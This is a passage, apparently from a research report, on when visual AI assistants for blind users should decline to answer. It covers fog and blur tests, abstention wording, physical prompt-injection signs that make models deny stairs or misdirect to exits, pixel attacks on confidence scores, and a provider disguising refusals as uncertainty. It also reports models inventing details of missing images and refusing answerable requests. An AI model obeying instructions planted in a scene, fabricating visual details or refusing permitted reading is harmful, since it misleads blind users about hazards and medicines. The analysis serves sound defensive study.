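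| Visibility | Correct | Probability of chosen option | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear" | Chose "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 100% | 95% | 1% | 0% |
| 62.5 m | 97% | 99% | 95% | 8% | 1% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 91% | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| 7.8 m | 38% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 53% |
| 1.95 m | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% | 64% |

In the thickest fog the model was guessing, yet it stated 90% confidence, so a threshold of 0.8 on stated confidence would have given no protection. In a test on 300 of the photos, asking the model for a low number when the image was unclear raised its average stated confidence in the thickest fog from 90% to 96%.

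Fauzan and Surya summarise the delay in one number, the blind-spot width:

$$W=\log_{10}\frac{V_{\text{acc}}}{V_{\text{aware}}}$$

V_acc is the visibility at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its value on the clear photo to the level of guessing. V_aware is the corresponding halfway point for a confidence score, or for the abstention rate as it rises to 100%. A positive W means the warning comes later than the errors. For Qwen3-VL-2B, accuracy reached its halfway point of 62% at 12.4 metres. The probability of the chosen option had still not reached its halfway point at 1.95 metres, where the fog is 6.4 times as thick, so W is at least 0.80.

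In three of the other four models, that probability was similarly slow to fall. In the fourth, SmolVLM2, it fell along with accuracy, but the model was underconfident even on clear photos. The stated confidence of the largest model, Qwen3-VL-4B, did fall, but only to 61% in the thickest fog, where the model was right 31% of the time.

### The wording of the abstain option

Giving the models an option to decline worked much better than using their confidence, but the result depended on how the option was worded. When the option was that the image was too unclear, four of the five models chose it more often as their accuracy fell, and W in fog was between −0.21 and −0.06, so the abstentions came slightly before the errors. When the option was only "I don't know", W for Qwen3-VL-2B rose to 0.18, which means that the fog had to be about 1.5 times as thick before the abstentions caught up with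 the errors. In murky water, this model never chose "I don't know" for more than 30% of the questions, even when its answers were no better than guesses. When the image was a plain grey rectangle, it named an object in 55% of cases, compared with 15% under the more specific wording.

The prompt's wording made almost no difference for Gemma-4-E2B. SmolVLM2 abstained too often, choosing "the image is too unclear" for 96% of the clear photos, although it could identify the object in 85% of them. A wording that works with one model may therefore not work with another, so developers need to test the prompt, and test it again whenever they change the model.

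The form of the question mattered even more. When Fauzan and Surya asked questions such as "Is the object inside the red box a dog?", with yes, no and "I cannot tell" as the options, the four models that had abstained sensibly before almost stopped abstaining. At 7.8 metres they abstained on at most 10% of questions, compared with 85% to 97% when they had to name the object. As the picture disappeared, they answered "no" instead. Blind users ask many yes-or-no questions, and a "no" that only means the model can't see anything could be dangerous if the question was whether a packet lists nuts or the hob is on.

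The study also shows how an ordinary robustness test could miss these failures. ImageNet-C, a standard set of image corruptions, has five levels of severity. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its fog levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres. At all five levels, the models stayed within five percentage points of their accuracy on clear photos, because the failures begin in thicker fog.

The results come from models with two to five billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the main commercial assistants. Fog over a street scene is also a poor substitute for a thumb covering a label, and the multiple-choice format invites the model to abstain, which a spoken question does not. Fauzan and Surya did not report the models' accuracy on the questions they still answered when allowed to abstain, so the study gives no risk figure for any of the wordings.

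Fauzan and Surya suggest a separate check of image quality that would trigger an abstention before the model receives the question, though they did not test one. If an assistant based on GPT-4.1 had declined every product photo that Garg and colleagues classed as flawed, it would have answered 39% of the 1,859 requests and been wrong in 1.5% of those answers, compared with 16% if it had answered every request. But it would have withheld 846 right answers to avoid 284 wrong ones. By the measure of effective reliability, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least three times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is plausible for medicines but doubtful for foods such as soup.

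## Inputs made to mislead the assistant

People can mislead an assistant on purpose, whereas glare or fog does so by accident. A user may test a new assistant with trick questions like those in AdVQA. A seller may want the assistant to repeat a false claim about a product. A third party, such as a prankster or a harasser, may put up a misleading sign in the camera's view.

If a packet's label is false, an accurate reading of it misleads a blind shopper just as the label misleads a sighted one. Text that a sighted person would ignore can also mislead the assistant itself. The assistant may then give a wrong answer with high confidence, withhold a right answer, or follow an instruction written in the scene as if the user had given it.

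There appears to be no documented attack of this kind on a blind person's assistant, and the results below come from staged tests. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a blind person may never learn that a misleading sign was there.

### Misleading words beside an object

*Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, traces the problem to a 2021 finding by Goh and colleagues. They stuck handwritten labels on objects, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, identified each object as whatever was written on its label.

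In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 1,162 photos, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. The models had to choose between the object's name and the written word, such as "clock" and "taxi". For comparison, the researchers covered the writing and asked again.

| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, misleading word visible |
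|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, and the weakest model in the table scored below that, so it usually followed the note. Because the LLaVA models all process images with the same network, their results support Westerhoff and colleagues' conclusion that a larger language model helps. But Gemma 3 did worse with 12 billion parameters (52%) than with 4 billion (58%).

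The wrong answers can also have high confidence scores. In one example from the paper, a model gave "taxi" a probability of 87.6% for a photo of a clock. An assistant that abstains only when confidence is below 80% would still have given that answer.

These models are old, and current ones may well ignore a note that labels a clock a taxi. A deceptive label is harder to dismiss because it is plausible. For example, a sticker that reads "decaffeinated" on a jar of ordinary coffee fits everything else in the photo.

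### Instructions in the scene

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, studied signs with instructions for the model, with blind users among the intended victims. They put printed signs in real indoor spaces, took more than 200 photos with Meta smart glasses and tested 12 models. Some signs instructed the model not to analyse the scene, some gave the wrong direction to an exit, and some instructed it to say the way ahead was flat when there were stairs. The table shows how often the signs worked.

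| Model | Answer suppressed | Wrong direction | Hazard denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Average of all 12 models | 34% | 37% | 49% |

The averages are calculated from the published results. Almost every published rate is a multiple of one in 26, so each is probably based on about 26 photos. The paper's summary gives a maximum of 60% for real scenes, but these results reach 100%. Li and colleagues also chose the most effective wording in advance, so the rates apply to a prepared attacker in good conditions. Across all tasks, increasing the distance from one metre to two and a half metres reduced the success rate from 67% to 29% against Qwen3-VL-235B and from 26% to zero against GPT-4o.

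An attacker doesn't need to know what the user will ask. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed signs to work whatever the question was. The signs succeeded 70% to 98% of the time in simulated environments. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, even when the researchers varied the distance, lighting, text rotation and motion blur.

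Larger models were generally more vulnerable in Li and colleagues' tests, whereas larger language models resisted the sticky notes better. This may be because a stronger model is better at recognising that a note is irrelevant, but also better at reading and following an instruction.

### Changing the confidence but not the answer

An attacker can also change the confidence score without changing the answer. Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to show this for image classifiers, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021). They made tiny changes to the pixels that lowered the model's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong, while leaving all of its classifications the same.

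One attack targeted SelectiveNet, a classifier that learns during training when to abstain. One version of the attack raised the error rate among answered images from 0.67% to 8.29% while accuracy over all images stayed at 93.54%, so a developer who monitored only overall accuracy would not have noticed it. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, later found that an attacker could badly distort a model's confidence with a small number of queries, and that existing defences had significant limitations.

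Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, extended the attack to models that write free-form answers. They changed each colour value in an image by at most 8 on a scale of 255 and rejected any change that altered even one character of the answer. They attacked seven confidence signals, including token probabilities and probes of the model's internal state, in four models on three sets of questions.

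Before the attack, a right answer outscored a wrong one 72% to 83% of the time, taking the median signal for each model and set of questions. Afterwards it did so at most 9% of the time, so a higher score had become a sign that an answer was wrong. That attacker knew which answers were right. An attacker without this knowledge can push high scores down and low scores up. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested this on two signals, a right answer outscored a wrong one only 26% to 46% of the time, which is still worse than chance.

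They also simulated a system that abstains, with its threshold set to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. In the worst case, the attack got 84.8% of the previously rejected wrong answers accepted. They then adjusted the results for how often each model is normally wrong. When the attack targeted the system's own confidence signal, the accepted answers were less accurate in all 12 combinations than if the system had answered every question.

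This attack requires access to the model's internals and control of the image file, and the attacker must compute the changes separately for each image. It is therefore not a realistic threat to someone photographing a can of soup. It is more plausible for a picture on a shopping site or in a message, if the user's assistant runs on an openly available model. Resaving the image as a JPEG at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attacker could move the score by between a quarter and two-thirds. The study did not evaluate agreement across several sampled answers, which may or may not hold up better.

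### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

Suppose a service answers when the score is at least 0.8, and an attacker can move any score by up to 0.1. The attacker can raise a wrong answer's score from 0.75 to 0.85, and the user will hear that answer. The service could block it by raising the threshold to 0.9, but the attacker could then lower a right answer's score from 0.97 to 0.87, and the user would not hear the right answer.

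More generally, if an attacker can move scores by δ, a service must raise its threshold from τ to τ + δ to keep out every wrong answer that originally scored below τ. The attacker can then suppress any right answer that originally scored below τ + 2δ. In this example, τ + 2δ is 1.0, so the attacker could suppress almost any answer.

An attack can force an abstention that sounds normal. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks LLaVA 1.5 for the value of x in an equation in an image. Under attack, the model outputs an apology and a request for the equation. With the paper's defence switched on, it outputs 4 as the value of x. A blind user who heard the apology would probably blame the photo and take another.

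An attacker may try to overload whatever handles the questions the system declines. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied classifiers that abstain unless they can prove that small changes to the image would not affect the result. The researchers corrupted 1% of the training data to plant a hidden trigger that cut the share of provable predictions by up to 95 percentage points. A similar attack on a visual assistant that hands declined questions to sighted volunteers could leave users waiting in a long queue.

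### Partial remedies

Li and colleagues tested a filter that finds text in the photo, uses a language model to rate how likely each piece is to be a malicious instruction, and blurs the suspicious pieces. The filter reduced the attacks' average success rate from 34% to 3.5% for suppressed answers, from 37% to 3.4% for wrong directions, and from 49% to 8% for denied hazards. But even with the filter, Claude Sonnet 4 denied the hazard in 23% of cases. Blurring also poses a particular problem for blind users, because genuine signs and labels often contain instructions. A filter that mistook "Do not enter" or "Take with food" for an attack would remove information the user needs.

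In principle, a better approach is to let the model read text in images without following instructions in it. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested a standing instruction to treat such text as material to summarise, never as a command. The instruction reduced the attack success rate from 47–85% to 11–36%, which is useful but far from safe.

Training the model has given stronger results. *SecPO* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to ignore instructions hidden in written documents, and the protection carried over to images. The *Repeat-After-Me* attack never succeeded against the trained model, but it succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the original model and one with an earlier defence. Training lowered the model's score on ordinary questions about documents only from 96.0% to 95.2%. These attacks tried to make the model leak private information or misuse other software, so the result may not carry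 over to a sign about stairs. The training also offers no obvious protection against a false statement such as "decaffeinated", which contains no instruction for the model to ignore.

Comparing several video frames can expose a misreading caused by glare, because glare moves as the camera moves. But a misleading sign stays in view, and the evidence suggests it would mislead the model in most frames. Viewing the sign at a 45-degree angle lowered the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B only from 61% to 52%, and Ling and colleagues' signs also worked under varied conditions. Agreement between frames is better evidence of a correct answer if some frames leave out the suspicious text, so an assistant could ask the user to turn the object round.

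A second model that checks the answers gives limited protection. In Khanmohammadi and colleagues' tests, the checker ranked a right answer above a wrong one 66% of the time on unaltered images. That rate fell to 57% when the attacker had no access to the checker, and to 29% when the attacker had full access.

An assistant can also say where its answer comes from, for example, "A paper sign says the exit is on the right, but I can't see the exit." The user then knows to ask somebody or look for other evidence. Li and colleagues did not count a wrong direction as a successful attack if the model attributed it to the sign.

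A system can report a conflict between an object and its label only if it can judge the object without relying on the label. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) switched off the parts of CLIP that carry information about written words. This improved CLIP's performance on mislabelled images by up to 22% and reduced its accuracy on ordinary ones by less than 1%. An assistant can't use such a model to read post, but it could run one alongside its main model to detect that an object labelled "taxi" looks like a clock. That would not help with the coffee, because both kinds look the same.

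I would start by having the assistant name the source of its answer, because this removes no information and also works for false statements. Its value depends on whether users act on that information, which these experiments did not measure.

### A provider that pretends to be unsure

The provider itself can misuse abstention. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe a hypothetical lender that avoids openly rejecting certain applicants by labelling their cases "uncertain" and sending them through a long review. A visual assistant's provider could likewise disguise refusals as abstentions by claiming uncertainty about photos that are expensive to process or that show a competitor's products. There is no evidence here that any provider does this.

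Rabanser and colleagues showed that it is technically possible to make a model unsure about a chosen group of people. They trained a model to estimate age from photos by choosing one of 12 age groups, then retrained it to be unsure about white men. For these faces, the training aimed to give the correct age group a probability of about 22% and each of the others about 7%. The correct age group would still be the most probable, but a system that required a probability well above 22% would withhold the answer. Accuracy on these faces was 61.7% before the retraining and 61.8% after it, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

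A calibration check can detect the change, because answers with about 22% confidence are right far more often than 22% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 6.7 to 17.3 percentage points over the whole test set. Rabanser and colleagues propose an audit in which an outside auditor supplies test photos and the provider runs the model on them. The provider then shows that the gap is within an agreed limit by using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The auditor learns whether the model passed but does not see its parameters.

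For the age model, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photo. An audit with 1,000 photos would take almost four days, and the models behind visual assistants are far larger. The test photos must also include enough examples from the group the provider is targeting, or the audit will miss the problem. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident.

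The audit checks confidence scores, so it would not by itself catch a provider that did not distort its scores but set a higher threshold for some users. To help detect this at lower cost, an auditor could send the same photos and questions from different accounts and compare how often the assistant declines to answer. To test for unequal treatment of products or languages, the auditor would need different photos that are equally easy to read.

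## Which questions current assistants decline, and why

Even an honest provider's assistant can decline for reasons that have little to do with whether its answer would be right. The diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues shows how this happens in daily life. In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people each spent two weeks using VisionPal, an application the researchers modelled on Seeing AI and built on GPT-4o. Participants took a photo, heard a one-sentence description of it and could then ask questions. The researchers told the model to keep the description short and useful to a blind person but gave it no rules about when to decline, so its refusals reflect how OpenAI had trained it.

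### How one application handled 549 questions

The participants made 551 diary entries and asked 626 questions. The researchers judged 549 of the questions answerable from the photo and sorted VisionPal's replies to them.

| Reply | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 56.6% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6.4% |
| Partly false | 43 | 7.8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14.4% |
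| Declined | 59 | 10.8% |
| Ignored the question, or technical failure | 22 | 4.0% |

VisionPal answered 468 questions, a coverage of 85%, and 122 of those answers contained something false, a risk of 26%. If only entirely false answers count as errors, the risk is 17%. The higher figure is the better guide for blind users, because someone who hears a partly false cooking instruction can't tell which part to ignore.

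Even if incomplete answers earn full credit, the 346 acceptable answers outweigh the 122 false ones in effective reliability only if a false answer does less than 2.8 times as much harm as an acceptable one does good. False answers about medicine doses do more harm than that, and VisionPal sometimes misread doses, for example confusing 100 mg with 200 mg.

GPT-4o is an old model, and all 20 participants were experienced users of such tools. One participant had 46 of the 375 conversations, many about his own clay sculptures. The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate a current product's error rate, but the study still shows which questions a model declined and which it should have declined.

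### Private letters and unreadable labels

VisionPal had the most trouble with requests to read text, which were also the most common type of question. The figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| | Reading text | All other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 156 | 393 |
| Declined | 28 (18%) | 31 (8%) |
| Answered | 118 | 350 |
| Answers with false content | 54 (46%) | 68 (19%) |

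Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that the application declined most of the 28 text requests because it treated the content as sensitive. When text was unreadable, it still gave a confident-sounding answer. A developer who saw only this table might miss the problem, because the application declined most often where it was least reliable, as a selective model should.

Most of the declined text requests were therefore refusals, although the study counts every declined question as an abstention. A refusal lowers coverage without making the remaining answers safer. Suppose VisionPal had answered the 59 questions it declined, with its usual 26% error rate, and had instead declined 59 of the questions it got wrong. It would still have answered 468 questions, but its error rate would have been about 17% instead of 26%.

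The refusals were also inconsistent. VisionPal read one participant a whole letter with details of his salary, but it refused to read similar details from another participant's post. It refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, but gave two others descriptions of their own appearance. Another participant got past the restriction by accident when he misspelled a request to describe a man.

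About one in six diary entries contained sensitive material, such as medical or financial information or people's faces, so these refusals affected ordinary use. They may also teach users to reword a request to get past a refusal. A user who does this when the assistant can't read a blurred label may get a guess.

Participants rated how much they trusted the information in each completed entry. The average was 3.76 out of 5, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy", and only 26 of the 446 ratings were below 3. Low ratings typically followed errors that the participant had discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One man asked VisionPal whether there was blue mould on his cheese. It said there was none, but a friend nearby could see it.

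These ratings don't prove that people believed the false answers, because each rating covered a whole entry, including the opening description. That description contained nothing false 92% of the time, and in about a third of entries the participant asked no question. But a provider that relied on such ratings to find its errors would miss many of them.

### Questions without enough evidence

The diary study scored only the replies to answerable questions, so it can't show how often an assistant answers unanswerable ones. *Knowing When Not to Answer* measured this with a test set called MM-AQA. The set contains 2,079 questions from two existing collections, MMMU (college-level questions with images) and MMLongBench-Doc (questions about long documents). Of these, 942 were altered so that the evidence no longer supported an answer.

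The researchers damaged some images by covering at least 70% of the image with black rectangles, cropping half of it away, or darkening it until nothing was recognisable. For other items, they kept the image and changed the question, for instance by asking about something the image did not show. In the documents, they hid pages, altered numbers or added a note that contradicted the text. Two models checked every altered item, and people who reviewed a sample agreed that 98% of the altered items in it were unanswerable.

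The researchers then tried several ways of getting models to decline. One was a warning that spelled out the consequences of a wrong answer. Another was a second copy of the model, which checked the first one's answer and could replace it with "I don't know". These are the results on the MMMU questions:

| Set-up | GPT-5: right on answerable | GPT-5: declined unanswerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: right on answerable | Claude Sonnet 4.5: declined unanswerable |
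|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 68.3% | 4.9% | 60.7% | 1.2% |
| With warning | 61.8% | 37.2% | 59.7% | 41.7% |
| With second model checking | 53.6% | 61.7% | 38.2% | 82.9% |

With the standard prompt, Claude and GPT-5 both answered almost every question that had no supportable answer. The warning made them decline far more often without any retraining, so they must already have had some way to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Claude lost very few right answers as a result, and GPT-5 lost somewhat more. The checker caught the most unanswerable questions but also rejected many right answers.

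Whether the checker is worth having depends on how common unanswerable questions are. They make up almost half of MM-AQA but only 12% of the questions in the diary study. At 12%, based on the published rates, adding the checker to GPT-5 would stop about 70 answers to unanswerable questions and about 50 wrong answers to answerable ones for every 1,000 questions, but it would also remove about 130 right answers. A service would gain from this only if a false answer did more harm than a right answer did good. The exact numbers would differ in practice because the rates come from college-level science questions, which are a poor substitute for questions about everyday items such as soup cans. Any service that adds a checker should repeat this calculation with its own mix of questions.

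A method that needed no second model worked better for Claude on the MMMU questions. The researchers told Claude to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before deciding whether to answer. It then got 64.3% of the answerable questions right and declined 62.8% of the unanswerable ones. On the documents, however, the same instruction reduced right answers from 67.3% to 46.4%.

Using agreement between sampled answers to decide when to abstain worked poorly here. When the system abstained unless more than half of ten answers matched, it declined only 17.3% of the unanswerable MMMU questions, and right answers fell to 49.0%. Agreement may still help detect misread text, but this result is a reason not to rely on it to detect missing evidence.

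### Gaps that models miss

When Claude received the warning and an instruction to reason step by step, its success also depended on how the researchers had made a question unanswerable.

| Alteration | Declined |
|---|---|
| **MMMU questions** | |
| Question rewritten so that the image can't answer it | 78.5% |
| Question made ambiguous or contradictory | 45.8% |
| Image darkened, blurred or crossed with bars | 43.3% |
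| Image mostly covered or cropped | 26.2% |
| **Document questions** | |
| Evidence hidden or blurred | 86.4% |
| Numbers or tables altered | 71.4% |
| Question moved outside what the document covers | 64.8% |
| Contradictory note added | 37.6% |

*Knowing When Not to Answer* explains the pattern by how obvious the gap is. A blanked-out page is obviously missing something, but a picture with black patches still has visible fragments, so a model asked a sensible question about it may fill in the rest. The two types of missing evidence produced the highest and lowest rates in the table, so we can't conclude that models reliably decline when evidence is missing.

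The 26.2% figure is probably the most relevant to a visual assistant, because a label with a thumb over it, or one that runs off the edge of the photo, is more like a partly covered picture than a missing page. The figure comes from only 80 images, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, but it would still be well below the rate for hidden document evidence.

The low figure for contradictory notes is harder to interpret because the researchers left the original evidence intact. They counted a model as failing if it disregarded the stray note and gave the original answer, though a person might reasonably do the same. For a blind user, the best reply would often be to read out both statements, which is neither a plain answer nor an abstention.

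### Newer models and missing pictures

AI models often describe images they were never given, although a missing image ought to be the easiest case for abstention because there is nothing to misread. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent models questions about an image in 20 subject areas without attaching any image or mentioning that it was absent. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, they described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

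The invented details included number plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues point out that a failed upload could cause the same behaviour in ordinary use. A sighted user might notice that no picture had appeared in the chat, but a blind user could hear an expiry date for a carton whose photo the model never received. An application can prevent this failure by checking that the image file has arrived before calling the model.

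A newer version of a model can also be worse at this. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and counted how often each model still attempted an answer.

| Model | Strict answer format | Lenient answer format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts that demand a strict output format, such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows such an instruction exactly can't say that the chart is missing, and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to following it than its predecessor did. But GPT-5.2 also did worse than its predecessor when the format was lenient, so strict formats don't explain the whole increase.

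Developers of visual assistants may well instruct the model to reply with only the number or only the colour, because short spoken answers are convenient. Any such instruction should also allow the model to answer "can't tell".

The public evidence for the latest generation is indirect. The vision tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use disallowed requests that combine text and images, so they measure refusal rather than abstention. In the test closest to a missing image, the model is given a task that needs a search tool, but the tool is unavailable. The test measures whether the model discloses this in its final message. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

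That is a large improvement, but it may not carry over to photos. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the rate of deceptive replies in ordinary traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6%, and the failure rate with broken browsing tools hardly changed (9.4% to 9.1%). But GPT-5.2 tried to answer without the image much more often than GPT-5.1 did.

The leading models of late 2025 therefore still answered without enough visual evidence, as earlier research had found of older models. No comparable public test appears to exist for the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released in the autumn of 2026. They may do much better, but a provider should not assume so. It can check by sending them its users' typical questions with the photo removed, blacked out, or replaced by one of a different product.

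### Why models answer without enough evidence

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". In terms of effective reliability, the penalty c and the threshold c/(1 + c) are both zero, so a guess with any chance of being right is worth making.

Guessing works especially well on tests with images. Asadi and colleagues gave four leading models the questions from six widely used tests without the images, and the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. A developer who uses such tests to choose between versions of a model may therefore favour the version that guesses better over the one that relies more on the image.

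VisionPal's descriptions were much more accurate than its answers to questions. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues think the likely reason is a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to produce replies that people rate highly. Raters tend to like answers that sound helpful and dislike "I am unsure", so the model learns to give plausible answers. The researchers did not test this explanation.

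A simpler explanation may account for much of that difference. A model that describes a photo can choose what to mention. If the brand on a can is clear and the cooking time is blurred, it can name the soup and leave out the time. If the user then asks for the cooking time, the model has to either answer or abstain. This would happen even if the raters had no bias against uncertainty, although such a bias would make a false answer more likely than an abstention.

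The training examples may also be part of the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) notes that training does not cover questions paired with a blank or unrelated image, so the model does not learn how to respond to them. It answers as if it had inferred what the image shows from the question. To correct this, the researchers trained a model to distinguish the right image for a question from wrong ones and to decline when the image did not support an answer.

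After this training, the model no longer answered questions about blank images. The remaining failures mostly involved genuine images of the right kind, but not the ones the questions were about. The model also declined some questions with valid images. The improvement suggests that a gap in training causes at least part of the problem. The remaining failures matter to blind users, who may photograph the wrong one of two similar medicine boxes, or the back of a packet when the answer is on the front.

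These explanations are compatible but lead to different remedies. A developer who buys access to a finished model can't change its grading or training, but can rewrite a prompt that leaves no room for abstention. The results with warnings suggest rewriting the prompt is worth trying first.

### Why models decline questions they could answer

Instructions to be careful can also make assistants decline too often. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three small open models the same questions about the same images twice. The second time, they added an instruction to decline whenever the answer was uncertain, unsupported or not explicitly visible. They call this a safety instruction, but it concerns evidence rather than forbidden content, so the resulting declines are abstentions, not refusals.

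The table shows how often each model declined to answer, before and after the instruction. GQA questions are about objects and their relationships, and POPE questions are about whether a particular object is in the picture.

| Model | VQA v2 | GQA | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% → 32% | 0% → 28% | 0% → 56% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 0% → 13% | 0% → 3% | 0% → 4% |
| Phi-3 Vision | 7% → 44% | 4% → 40% | 6% → 36% |

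The same instruction barely affected LLaVA on two of the collections but made Qwen3-VL-8B decline more than half of the POPE questions. Part of that figure may come from how the researchers identified abstentions, since their examples include the reply "Not visible". If the question is whether there is a dog in the picture, that reply is close to "no" and may be correct.

Gupta and Chakraborty also checked whether the models had stopped using the image when they declined to answer. They corrupted each image and measured how much this changed the model's score for the first token of its original reply. The score depended on the image even when the model declined, so losing access to the image did not cause the refusals.

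They conclude that the models could identify the answer from the image but withheld it. The measurement alone doesn't establish this, because the first token of a declined reply is the start of the abstention, and the image should influence that token even when a system abstains correctly. Their examples are better evidence, because in many of them the model correctly described clearly visible objects under the ordinary instruction but declined to under the cautious one.

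A visual assistant can decline too often because of a general instruction to be careful or because of a content rule, and the two need different corrections. If the instruction makes the assistant withhold the colour of a plainly visible shirt, the developer can soften it. Softening it won't help if a content rule stops the assistant from reading a user's own post to them.

Developers seem to be reducing unnecessary refusals. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. This should help blind people read letters and bank statements more independently, but only if the assistant can also recognise when it can't read the text. If VisionPal had answered the 28 text requests it declined, with its usual error rate for text, it would have given users about 13 more false answers.

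## What the assistant should say when it does not answer

When an assistant abstains, the user still hears a reply, though the formulas treat abstention as giving no answer. The wording of that reply affects whether the user takes another photo, calls somebody or guesses. An assistant can decline and give a reason, ask for a better photo, give the part of the answer it is sure of, offer a guess and say that it is one, or hand the question to a person. It can also combine these.

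### Five replies to one medicine label

Suppose a user photographs a pill bottle and asks, "What strength are these tablets?" The drug's name, levothyroxine (a thyroid medicine), is legible. The visible part of the strength is "25 micrograms", but glare covers the space just before the 2. Levothyroxine comes in both 25- and 125-microgram tablets, so the label could show either strength.

| Reply | What the user hears | What can go wrong |
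|---|---|---|
| Decline with a reason | "I can't read the strength because there's glare on the label." | The user still doesn't know the strength |
| Ask for a better photo | "Keep the phone still, turn the bottle slightly and try again." | The next photo may be no better |
| Give the certain part | "This is levothyroxine. I can't read the strength." | The user may overlook what is missing |
| Give a marked guess | "It's probably 25 micrograms, but it could be 125." | The user may remember only the 25 |
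| Hand off | "A volunteer could read this with you. Shall I call one?" | The user has to wait, and a stranger sees the label |

The most dangerous reply would be a plain "25 micrograms". The assistant can read both digits, but there could be a hidden 1 in front of them, which would make the true strength 125 micrograms, five times as much. An assistant that reports only what it is certain of therefore has to report a complete fact, such as the name of the medicine, rather than whichever digits it can read.

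For this bottle, a sensible reply would combine several of the five: "I can't read the strength because of glare. The medicine is levothyroxine. Turn the bottle slightly and try again, or I can call someone." The reply starts with the strength because the user asked about it.

### Giving a reason

Users tend to blame themselves when the assistant doesn't give a reason. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, a 2026 interview study, found that participants often attributed an assistant's low-stakes errors to their own lighting or camera alignment, and linked this to the lack of specific feedback. Users who wrongly blame their photo may keep retaking it, and may also think the model is better than it is.

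When the assistant doesn't answer, the reason it gives has to be true. A confidence score can't supply that reason, because a low score indicates that an answer may be wrong but not why. A vision-language model that has to give a reason may produce a plausible but false one, such as poor light, as easily as it produces a plausible but false medication dose. This may have happened to the blind survey respondent who was repeatedly told there wasn't enough light in places where there surely was.

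A developer can keep the assistant from inventing excuses by tying each reason it gives to a separate measurement, such as brightness, blur or whether text runs off the edge of the photo. If none of these shows a problem, the assistant can say, "The photo looks clear, but I don't recognise this product." The user then knows that another photo probably won't help. If a content rule prevents the answer, the assistant should say so.

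### Asking for a better photo

Google's Guided Vision already tells users how to move the camera. According to Keverenge, Google developed it with Aira and more than 1,000 members of Aira's tester network, for tasks such as reading tiny labels, identifying appliance controls and finding a dropped earbud. Keverenge gives no figures on how often the directions lead to a usable view or a correct answer.

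Indirect evidence suggests that retaking a flawed photo could help a lot. When Garg and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on product photos, it was right on 98.5% of clean photos and 74.9% of flawed ones. The clean and flawed photos showed different products, so the gap gives only a rough idea of how much a retake could improve accuracy.

Whether to ask depends on how likely the next photo is to be good and how much trouble it is to take. Let q be the chance that the next photo is clear, k the cost of taking it, and V the average score of the best reply to each kind of photo, on the scale of effective reliability. Asking is worthwhile when

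$$k<q\,(V_{\text{clear}}-V_{\text{poor}})$$

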